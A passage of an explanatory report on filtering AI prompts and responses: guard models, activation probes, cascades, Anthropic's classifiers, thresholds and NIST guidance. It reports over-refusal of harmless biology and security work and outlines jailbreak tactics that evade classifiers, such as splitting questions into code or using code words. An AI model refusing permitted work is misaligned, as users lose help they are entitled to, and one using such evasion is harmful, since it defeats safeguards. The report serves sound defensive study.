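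Uber tested several language models and wanted 90% of checks to finish within 100 milliseconds. Network and serving delays made models behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs too slow. Uber chose Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about three billion for each token. In these tests, it had a median delay of 95 milliseconds and approved 99–100% of legitimate requests, but it also approved 15% of general attacks. A similar model, Qwen3-VL-30B, approved only 7% of those attacks, but its median delay was 150 milliseconds and it blocked up to 4% of legitimate requests. Uber accepted about twice as many missed attacks in return for less delay and fewer blocked legitimate requests.

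The wording of the description turned out to matter a great deal. The team built a test set called PAGE, with 2,180 messages for four assistants that handle office work, Slack, banking and travel. It then gave the same model different information about each assistant's job:

| Information given to the model | Attacks blocked | Off-topic requests blocked | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
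| General description of the assistant | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| List of allowed requests and responses | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| The same list, revised after a review of errors | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| List of forbidden requests and responses only | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Revised allowed list and forbidden list together | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

A list of forbidden requests is a poor way to keep an agent on topic, since nobody can list everything a travel assistant shouldn't do. Adding a forbidden list to a list of allowed requests caught more attacks but more than doubled the share of legitimate messages blocked. The team preferred the allowed list alone. The extra false alarms might be acceptable for an assistant that can move money.

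PAGE probably overstates how well the allowed list works, because the team labelled the messages using the same list that it gave to the model. Many messages also came from templates or another language model, so they may be more uniform than real traffic. Uber reports lower error rates in production, where it blocks under 1% of legitimate interactions and lets through under 2% of those it should block.

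After Uber improved its servers, the median check took 19 to 25 milliseconds on a single accelerator (a chip for running AI models) at loads of 5 to 50 requests a second. Ninety per cent of checks finished within about 61 milliseconds. Those times exclude network delay. The checks are fast partly because the model writes only one token, "allow" or "block". The server can also reuse earlier computation for the instructions and policy that many requests share, which make up about 93% of the input.

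The filter does not inspect tool calls. It might still block a bad final response, but only after the tool calls have run. The tests didn't cover prompt injections in retrieved documents.

### Classifiers that read activations

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers at each of its layers, called activations. An activation classifier, or probe, looks for patterns in these numbers that go with harmful content. The simplest version is linear:

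s(x) = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations at the current token, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. The probe learns w and b from labelled examples. The function σ maps its input to a number between 0 and 1.

A probe adds little computation because it reads activations the protected model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate model with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

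Training a probe to stop a response partway through is hard because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must give a score at every token. If two exchanges begin with the same paragraph and only one turns harmful later, ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 0.5, even though the paragraph is harmless.

The team at Anthropic made two changes to the training. First, it averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token couldn't trigger a block. Second, it gave more weight to errors at tokens where the probe was more confident of harm. Training then penalized the probe only slightly for giving the shared paragraph a low score, but still heavily for a confident false alarm. In tests on about 7,000 saved exchanges from people trying to break Anthropic's safeguards, roughly 1.4% of attacks got past the best probe. The probe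 was nearly as good as a separate guard model built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

Google has also added probes to Gemini in production, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The shop couldn't add probes to a model it reaches only through an API, because the provider keeps the activations on its own servers.

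Probes are also less flexible than a written policy. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe for one fixed policy and one model. A language model labeled the probe's training data, so the probe probably reproduces some of that model's mistakes. The team hopes to develop probes that users can direct with written instructions. The paper does not establish whether a probe would still work on a model that tried to evade it.

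Another approach translates activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards reconstructions that are closer to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped reveal cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its responses didn't mention one.

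The descriptions may be inaccurate, because training rewards a good reconstruction and does not directly reward a truthful explanation. Anthropic runs monitors based on this kind of translation in production, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. He expects monitors that read only a model's output and written reasoning to become less useful, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

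### Cascades

A cascade runs a detector that needs little compute on every message and sends only the suspicious or doubtful ones to a detector that needs more. If the first detector uses c₁ units of compute per message, the second uses c₂, and a share p of messages reaches the second, the average compute per message is c₁ + p·c₂.

In one cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first detector cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore cost about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the second detector on everything. The first detector accounted for more than three-quarters of that cost, so making it cheaper would save much more than making the second one cheaper.

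In a cascade, the second detector can't catch violations that the first one misses. If the first flags 95% of violations and the second flags 90% of those, the cascade catches only 85.5%. Operators therefore set a low threshold for the first stage. Its false alarms use some computing time but don't block anyone unless the second stage also flags them.

In some cascades, the first detector can either allow or block a message when the case is clear. In Uber's hybrid design, a message very close to an allowed example goes through immediately, one very close to a forbidden example is blocked, and the language model classifies the rest. The first stage can also detect a subject instead of an attack. OpenAI has used a fast classifier to detect conversations about biology, and only those go through a second check that needs more compute.

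### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic combined several of these methods to protect its Claude models from universal jailbreaks, which are attack strategies that work on most questions in a dangerous field. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a written list of forbidden and permitted content, which they call a constitution. For chemical weapons, the constitution forbids content on purifying restricted chemicals but permits explanations of high-school chemistry. Listing permitted content helps limit false alarms.

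The team used a model without safety training to write prompts and responses for each category. The team then varied these by paraphrasing them, translating them and adding known jailbreaks, and used another model to generate new attacks. It also added harmless prompts and responses so that the classifiers would learn what normal use looks like.

One classifier checked the prompt and another checked the response as the model wrote it. After each token, the second classifier scored how likely the complete response was to be harmful, and stopped the response if the score exceeded the threshold. Because a stopped response can't resume, training gradually shifted from using each token's score separately to using the highest score so far.

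Anthropic then paid people to attack a prototype, a practice known as red-teaming. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took part actively, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model.

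That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Anthropic trained a second, more practical pair of classifiers on chemical weapons only and tested them with automated attacks. They cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86%, with Claude's safety training alone, to under 5%. They also added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The paper's abstract gives the red-teaming hours and the low refusal rate close together, but the two results come from different systems.

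The red-teaming also exposed a software error outside the classifiers that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team found this error.

For the successor, Cunningham and colleagues first looked for ways around the old design. Some attackers split a forbidden question into pieces, such as several functions in a computer program, and asked the model to put it together. Others told the model to use code words, so that the response looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the prompt. Such attacks also make the model less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, one reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%. The team worried that attackers would find versions that reduced accuracy less.

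Its solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. Context helps in other systems too. When Zhou and colleagues stopped giving their output check the source documents for each response, its accuracy fell from 96% to 69.5%.

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair, so the team put a smaller classifier in front of it. In the final version, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a guard model. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the guard model's. Combining the two works well because they tend to make different mistakes.

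| System | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and guard model together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

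A serious jailbreak here means one that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found no attack that got it to answer all eight. The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic between December 2025 and January 2026, when the system recorded its verdicts without blocking anyone.

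The reduction in compute is large and clear, but the gain in security is less certain because the final version's rate is based on a single successful attack. If the attempts were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.01 to 2.8 serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts, which includes the old design's rate of 1.9. The bounties and test questions also changed between rounds. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

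The paper compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. But when Anthropic retrained the old two-classifier design for the new comparison, its refusal rate was only 0.073%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from better training and different thresholds, and only a small part from the new design.

Anthropic has since automated much of the search for weaknesses. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company ran bounties against its biological-weapons classifiers from April to September 2026 and compared the results with those of an automated attack system. In October, Anthropic declared that it had met its goal of having the automated system find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants combined. Attackers with similar tools might also be able to find jailbreaks without hundreds of people.

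## Acting on a verdict: thresholds and false alarms

A detector's score has no effect until the checkpoint acts on it. The operator must choose an action and the threshold that triggers it. Both choices depend on how many harmless messages the detector flags and how much harm a wrong action would cause.

### Possible actions

| Action | Example at the shop | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The assistant answers as usual | Any violation goes through |
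| Warn | An employee sees "This looks like a password. Send anyway?" | People who see many warnings stop reading them |
| Redact | The checkpoint replaces a card number with a placeholder | The model may lose something it needed, such as a tracking number mistaken for a card number |
| Rewrite | A second model removes the promise of a $600 refund from a response | The new text may contain new errors |
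| Block | The customer gets an error message | A legitimate customer gets no help, and an attacker learns to try other wording |
| Send to another model | A less capable model answers | Harmless requests get worse answers |
| Hold for human review | An employee approves the refund before it runs | The customer waits, and the employee reads a private conversation |
| Suspend the account | The customer can no longer use the assistant | A single mistake affects all the customer's later requests |

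One detector can trigger several of these actions at different thresholds. For example, the shop might warn at a score of 0.5, hold refunds for review at 0.7 and block at 0.9. Allowing a message is also a decision, and Zhou and colleagues designed SAFESHIELD to record it the same way as a rejection.

Anthropic often sends flagged requests to another model. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests about subjects such as hacking and biology to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. A false alarm therefore gave the user a weaker answer instead of no answer.

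Anthropic offers the same models with fewer safeguards to approved organisations, under the name Mythos, so it is possible to estimate how much the safeguards weaken them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, reports scores of 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark. The safeguards probably account for most of that gap. Two months later, the gap was much smaller on a scientific benchmark, where Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

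### Precision when violations are rare

Suppose a provider receives one million prompts a day, of which 100 violate its policy. The base rate, the share of prompts that violate the policy, is 0.01%. The provider's detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, so it flags 95 violations and about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless prompts. Only 95 of the roughly 5,095 flagged prompts are violations, so precision is about 1.9%.

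In general, with base rate π, recall r and false positive rate f:

precision = π·r / (π·r + (1 − π)·f)

When violations are this rare, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate. Perfect recall would raise precision to only about 2.0%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% would leave about 500 false alarms and raise precision to about 16%.

The base rate matters just as much. Because 2% of the shop's prompts were violations, a detector with a false positive rate of 5% had a precision of 27% (18 of its 67 flags were correct). At a base rate of 0.01%, its precision would be about 0.2%.

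A second detector can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose it checks everything that the first one flags, keeps 95% of the true alarms and rejects 99% of the false ones:

| Detector | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, 0.5% false positive rate | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| One stage, 0.05% false positive rate | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 0.5% false positive rate, then a second stage | 90 | 50 | 64% |

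This calculation assumes that the second detector performs that well on messages the first one has flagged. A developer might have measured the 99% on ordinary harmless prompts, which are easier to classify. The second detector may well make the same mistakes as the first, such as flagging a nurse's question about lethal doses. If it rejected only 90% of the first detector's false alarms, precision would be about 15%.

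The cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested on real traffic suggests that 99% is achievable. Its first stage sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05% of all traffic, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. However, the first stage had a low threshold, so many of the messages it sent on were probably easy to clear. The 0.05% also includes correct refusals. At a base rate of 0.01%, one million prompts would produce 500 refusals, at least 400 of them false alarms.

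Precision determines how much time analysts spend reviewing alerts. At three minutes per alert, reviewing 5,095 alerts takes about 255 hours, or a day's work for 32 people. Reviewing the 140 alerts that remain after the second stage takes seven hours.

False alarms also accumulate over repeated checks. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, someone who sends 100 harmless prompts has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. Suspending accounts after a single flag would therefore punish many innocent users. Under the same assumption, an agent that makes 20 tool calls, with a check on each call and each result, would hit a false alarm in about 18% of harmless tasks, and a block at any step can end the whole task. In practice, errors cluster, so a toxicologist may trigger the detector every day while most people never do.

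### The cost rule

Blocking can be the right choice even when precision is low, because a missed violation can do much more harm than a wrong block. Let p be the probability that a message violates the policy, C_fp the harm from blocking a message that doesn't violate it, and C_fn the harm from letting a violation through.

If the checkpoint blocks the message, the expected cost is (1 − p)·C_fp, because the block is a mistake only if the message is harmless. If the checkpoint lets it through, the expected cost is p·C_fn. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

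p·C_fn > (1 − p)·C_fp

which rearranges to

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

Suppose a wrong block costs $5 in lost business and a rude message that gets through costs $1. The checkpoint should then block only messages that are more than 83% likely to be rude. If a missed request for help with a biological weapon has an expected cost of $10 million, the threshold falls to about one in two million. A provider that accepted those numbers would block almost any question close to the subject. A single threshold for both kinds of content would either let dangerous requests through or block many customers over mild rudeness.

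In the one-stage example with a precision of 1.9%, the detector flags about 53 harmless prompts for each violation. Blocking every flagged prompt is better than blocking none if missing a violation does more than 53 times as much harm as blocking a harmless prompt. A higher threshold might be better still, since prompts that barely reach the threshold are less likely to be violations than the average flagged prompt.

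The best threshold also depends on the action. Suppose missing an attack costs $20. If a wrong block costs $5, the checkpoint should block a message when the probability that it's an attack is above 20%. If sending the message to a weaker model costs a harmless user only $1, the checkpoint should do that above about 5%, provided the weaker model wouldn't help an attacker either.

The rule is hard to apply precisely because many detectors' scores aren't probabilities. An operator can estimate the probabilities by having people label a sample of messages at each score level and counting the violations, but the estimates go out of date when the base rate changes, for instance after a new jailbreak spreads online. The cost of a catastrophe is even harder to estimate. If it could be anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion, the threshold could be anywhere from one in 200,000 to one in 200 million.

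Some developers fix a refusal rate instead. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. This makes detectors easy to compare, but choosing 0.1% over 1% still involves judging how much false alarms matter relative to missed detections.

C_fn should include only the harm that blocking would prevent. In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have given attackers something new. Today, the same jailbreak would get the lowest rating, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. For the same reason, Anthropic wanted to let Fable 5 find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find.

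### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic has published no cost figures for Fable 5, but its reasoning resembles the cost rule. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set its classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, since a small bypass may unlock only requests that were probably harmless.

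Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with a margin so wide that it blocked nearly all biology queries, because misuse could be catastrophic. Building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic divided requests into four categories. Much of this work is dual-use, meaning that attackers and defenders both do it.

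| Category | Examples | Intended treatment for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power station | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
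| Benign use | Debugging, log analysis, incident response | Allow |

A penetration tester and a burglar might type the same request, but only the tester has the owner's permission. A classifier can't detect that permission from the text, so a better classifier wouldn't fully solve the problem.

### False alarms in security and biology

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes sessions from many people who never ask about a restricted subject. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 automatically rerouted his routine work on incident response and basic forensics. Anthropic lists incident response as a benign use, so at least some of this rerouting was a false alarm by the company's standards. Anthropic acknowledged that many users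 had called the safeguards too broad.

The safeguards then became stricter for some harmless work. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

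Anthropic found that much weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass had probably given attackers very little help. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also raises more false alarms in ordinary coding and debugging. Missing the bypass had led to Anthropic losing its main product for almost three weeks, regardless of how much direct harm the bypass caused.

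Later updates reduced the false alarms. In August, a rewritten biology classifier sent about 85% fewer requests to a weaker model in Anthropic's tests, mainly because it allowed everyday health and educational questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted. In September, Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities and told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Requests for penetration testing and exploit development still went to its Opus models.

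Independent tests have found large differences between providers. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set used the same task with a different target. In one set, the task was to design a protein that binds to a common human protein, to one from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a bacterial toxin. The team sent each request to 19 models five times:

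| Model | Harmless targets refused | Most dangerous targets refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |

The refusal rate for requests with harmless targets more than doubled from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7. Opus 4.5 already refused every request with a dangerous target, so this test couldn't show an improvement in detection, and it doesn't rule out that the stricter Opus 4.7 stops more jailbreaks. Refusing those requests can also be a mistake, because someone designing a protein that binds to a toxin may be working on an antidote. The team therefore wrote 15 more requests that were plainly harmful, and all four models in the table refused them every time. Grok 4.20 also refused few harmless requests, so a model can refuse obvious misuse without frequent false alarms.

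*BioTIER* (2026), a comparison of 52 models, also found that refusing more high-risk biology questions need not mean refusing more harmless ones.

Many of the refusals come from filters around the model. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a hidden danger. One routine task was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as a developer of antivenom might. One dangerous task was to explain how to produce a protein, and only the attached file showed that it was toxic.

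The team tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the dangerous ones. Nearly all the combinations refused the routine tasks more often. GPT-5.5's provider filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model declined only another 4%. The filters seem to have reacted to words such as "toxin" in the prompt and missed the dangers in the files.

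Wintermute and colleagues don't consider every refusal of a routine task a mistake, because some of the published research could be misused. The percentages therefore aren't strictly false positive rates, but they show how often a working biologist might be turned away.

Refusals can even interfere with safety work. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether models could screen genetic sequences for danger, using 100 harmless sequences and 100 stand-ins for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37 of the harmless sequences and 57 of the stand-ins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18 of the harmless sequences and 71 of the stand-ins. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, refused none.

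### Exemptions and appeals

Providers can reduce false alarms among professionals by checking who they are. Suppose one in 10,000 members of the public who ask how to grow a certain virus intends harm, compared with one in a million approved scientists. If the threshold for refusing is one in 100,000, the provider should refuse the public and answer the scientists, even when their requests are identical. A wrong block may also do more harm to a scientist's work, which would raise the threshold for refusing her.

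In November 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names on this basis. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards and is available to the public. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and only organisations Anthropic has vetted can use it. Security teams apply through the Cyber Verification Program and biologists through the Life Sciences Verification Program. The security programme also gives access to two less expensive models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with looser safeguards.

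The exemptions are limited by subject. Anthropic designed the life sciences programme to relax restrictions on professional research while keeping all other safeguards, so an approved biologist doesn't also get help with hacking. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which gives it a chance to detect misuse that it no longer blocks. It is also introducing a system that stores the data on the customer's infrastructure and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. This protects privacy but means the organisation has to investigate its own staff.

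OpenAI has a similar arrangement for biology. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. Before granting access, OpenAI considers safeguards such as an institution's biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

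Such programmes do little to help biologists without the backing of a large institution, who still face the public model's false alarms. Approved accounts are also more valuable to thieves than ordinary ones, and vetting an organisation doesn't guarantee that everyone who works there has good intentions.

Appeals are less developed than exemptions. Anthropic's August post on its biology safeguards invites user feedback but describes no way to appeal a single blocked request. Such an appeal would often come too late to be useful, and an immediate answer from a weaker model may help more. Appeals matter more after an account suspension, which lasts until somebody reverses it. A simpler remedy for a business such as the shop could be a link to a human employee in the message that tells a customer the assistant can't help.

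## What NIST documents say about inspection

The AI RMF does not mention inline inspection, and it does not discuss guardrails or the filtering of prompts and responses. It brings up large language models only as a possible subject for a profile. NIST released the framework two months after ChatGPT came out, and wrote it to cover many AI systems that never receive a prompt, such as a model that scores loan applications.

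The nearest phrase to runtime inspection is "real-time monitoring", which NIST lists among practical approaches to safety, along with simulation, realistic testing and the ability to shut down or change a system that departs from its intended behaviour. NIST does not specify what to monitor. In a driverless car, it could be the braking distance. For the shop's support assistant, it could be the prompts and responses, or the number of refunds per hour.

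### Subcategories that inspection can serve

Inspection can still help an organisation reach some of the framework's outcomes. Eleven of the 72 subcategories seem most relevant. The quoted words below are NIST's, and the last two columns are inferences about where inspection would fit.

| Subcategory | Outcome | What inspection could supply | What it leaves to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 1.5 | "Ongoing monitoring and periodic review of the risk management process" | Figures on blocks and false alarms for the review | The review itself, and who does it |
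| GOVERN 4.3 | Practices for "AI testing, identification of incidents, and information sharing" | An early sign of some incidents | Testing, and deciding whom to tell |
| MEASURE 2.4 | The system and its components are "monitored when in production" | A view of all traffic that passes the checkpoint | Components whose traffic takes another route |
| MEASURE 2.6 | The system "can fail safely", and safety metrics reflect "real-time monitoring" | A way to stop a dangerous response | Showing that the system is safe to deploy |
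| MEASURE 2.7 | Evaluation of "security and resilience" | Counts of detected attacks | Finding attacks that the detectors miss |
| MEASURE 2.10 | Examination of the system's "privacy risk" | Counts of personal data in prompts and responses | The privacy risk of inspection itself |
| MEASURE 3.1 | Tracking of "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks" | Trends in known types of violation | Risks that no category covers |
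| MANAGE 2.3 | Procedures to "respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk" | A place to add a new rule quickly | Recognising the risk, and repairing the damage |
| MANAGE 2.4 | Mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a misbehaving system | A gateway that can cut off a model | Deciding when to do it, and who may |
| MANAGE 4.1 | "Post-deployment AI system monitoring plans" | Part of the monitoring | User feedback, appeals and decommissioning |
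| MANAGE 4.3 | Communication and tracking of "incidents and errors" | Evidence of what happened | Telling the people affected |

MEASURE 2.4 is the closest match because it concerns the behaviour of a system in use. It covers the components that the organisation identified under Map, so the shop has to list them first. If the list includes the refund tool, a checkpoint that reads only the chat will not cover it.

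GOVERN 1.5 is a weaker match, although it begins with "ongoing monitoring", because it covers how the organisation monitors its own risk management process. The shop could inspect every prompt and still fall short of this outcome if nobody checked whether its policy, thresholds and staffing were working.

Inspection is also weaker on MEASURE 3.1 than it might appear, because a guard model usually sorts messages into categories chosen in advance. It can count familiar problems but may miss new ones. Suppose people start using the shop's assistant to write fake product reviews, and none of the guard model's categories covers this. An employee reading a random sample of unflagged conversations would probably notice the problem before the guard model flagged it.

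MANAGE 2.4 calls for the organisation to be able to take a whole AI system out of use. An inline block stops only one message, but a gateway can also shut off the whole system if it holds the only access keys to the model. NIST also wants the organisation to assign responsibility for the shutdown, so an employee on the night shift, for example, should know whether she is allowed to switch the system off.

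Most of these outcomes do not require blocking messages. Out-of-band monitoring could supply nearly all the information in the table, usually with less risk of disrupting the service. Blocking matters mainly for failing safely and for MANAGE 1.3, which covers responses to high-priority risks and lists mitigation as an option. NIST also describes secure AI systems as having "protection mechanisms that prevent unauthorized access and use". An organisation could reasonably count a checkpoint that blocks prompt injections as one of those mechanisms, but the framework gives no particular reason to prefer blocking over, say, restricting what the refund tool can do.

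### Applying the framework to the inspector

NIST defines an AI system broadly enough to include a guard model, so an organisation that follows the framework should apply it to the guard model too.

Under subcategory MAP 4.2, the organisation identifies and documents its internal risk controls, which would include the checkpoint that inspects prompts and responses. Under MEASURE 1.2, it regularly assesses the "effectiveness of existing controls", including reports of errors. An organisation that tested its detector only at installation would not achieve this.

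NIST's advice on accuracy is more concrete. It recommends considering false positive and false negative rates, testing under realistic conditions and documenting the method. It says organisations may also break the results down by segments of the data. The shop should test its detector on messages like those its customers send, since a score on a public benchmark could be misleading. It could also compare the false positive rates for English and Spanish messages. If the detector blocks harmless messages much more often in Spanish, the shop has a fairness problem, which comes under MEASURE 2.11.

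Under MEASURE 3.3, users should have a way to "report problems and appeal system outcomes". For example, a customer whose refund request was wrongly blocked could appeal through the shop's link to a human employee. MANAGE 4.1 also includes "appeal and override" in the monitoring plan.

If the shop buys its detector from another company, MANAGE 3.1, which calls for regular monitoring of third-party resources, also applies. GOVERN 6.2 calls for contingency processes for failures in high-risk third-party systems. The choice between failing open and failing closed belongs in those processes, and many organisations may be relying on a vendor's default without having made it.

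### Content filters in the generative AI profile

NIST's profile for generative AI is more explicit about filtering. The profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), has the same main title as the framework and is better known as AI 600-1. It contains 212 suggested actions, each attached to a subcategory. Only three refer to filtering a model's inputs or outputs, and two of those mention it only as an example in a list.

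The main NIST action on inspection is MG-3.2-005, under MANAGE 3.2. NIST suggests content filters to prevent a system from generating inappropriate, harmful, false, illegal or violent content. The filters can be "rule-based or leverage additional machine learning models", and they can flag both inputs and outputs. This covers most inline inspection, from word lists to guard models.

The action is specific about types of content but gives almost no guidance on how well the filter should work. NIST specifies no recall, false positive rate, threshold or maximum delay. It also doesn't specify whether the filter should read tool calls and retrieved documents, or what should happen when the filter fails. The shop could therefore install a filter that only checks for 50 forbidden words and argue that it had followed the suggestion.

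The list includes "false" content, which is particularly hard to detect. A filter might need only the text to detect instructions for making a weapon, but it needs the product's specifications to detect a false claim that a tablet's battery lasts 20 hours. Most detectors in common use were not built to check facts.

NIST labels each action with the risks it addresses. MG-3.2-005 has labels for information integrity, harmful bias, dangerous or hateful content, and obscene content, but none for information security or data privacy. NIST therefore seems to have had harmful content in mind more than prompt injections or leaked passwords. It deals with those risks through other actions:

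| Action | What NIST suggests | How the shop might do it |
|---|---|---|
| GV-3.2-003 | Set criteria for the queries an application should refuse | Write the policy that its guard model enforces |
| MP-4.1-009 | Detect personal or sensitive data in generated output | Scan responses for other customers' addresses |
| MS-2.5-006 | Regularly review guardrails, especially in novel circumstances | Retest its detectors when the assistant gets a new tool |
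| MS-2.6-006 | Verify that the system properly handles queries that could lead to misuse | Send known jailbreaks through the checkpoint |
| MS-2.7-007 | Red-team the system against prompt injection and other attacks | Hide instructions in test damage reports |
| MS-2.8-001 | Compile statistics on actual policy violations | Count the flags that an employee has confirmed |
| MS-2.11-002 | Measure how often denigrating content occurs, for instance by labelling a sample of traffic | Have people read a random sample of conversations |
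| MG-3.1-001 | Apply controls such as input and output filtering to third-party AI | Inspect its traffic with the company that supplies its model |

These actions also leave gaps. MP-4.1-009 covers personal data in the model's output, but not customer records that an employee pastes into a prompt. NIST suggests testing whether prompt injection attacks work but does not specify a runtime defence against them. The measurement in MS-2.11-002 does not need inline inspection, because people can label the sample days later.

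### Real-time monitoring of provenance

In action MG-3.2-006 of the profile, NIST also suggests monitoring generated content in real time for characteristics "related to content provenance", and alerting a person when the content departs from the desired standard. Provenance means the origin and history of a piece of content, such as whether an AI model made an image and who has edited it since. A system that checks watermarks on images would fit this action better than an inline inspection system that looks for jailbreaks.

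Two actions under MANAGE 2.2 also call for real-time tools, again for provenance. NIST applies the idea more broadly in its advice on buying AI products, suggesting that vendor assessments address ongoing monitoring, alerting and "real-time reporting tools" (GV-6.1-009). But this advice is about keeping track of suppliers, and an organisation could follow it without reading any prompts.

The profile emphasizes provenance because the public working group that advised NIST limited its work to governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. NIST says the suggested actions mainly address those four subjects, which do not include monitoring a system in use.

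This probably also explains why the profile has no actions for MEASURE 2.4 or MEASURE 3.1, although both concern systems in use. NIST says it may add the missing subcategories later. In the meantime, it refers organisations to the AI RMF and its Playbook, an online collection of suggestions for carrying out the framework.

A reader who looks for runtime controls under security or monitoring could also easily miss the filter action, because it is in MANAGE 3.2, which concerns the monitoring and maintenance of pre-trained models.

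### Vassilev's mapping of guardrails

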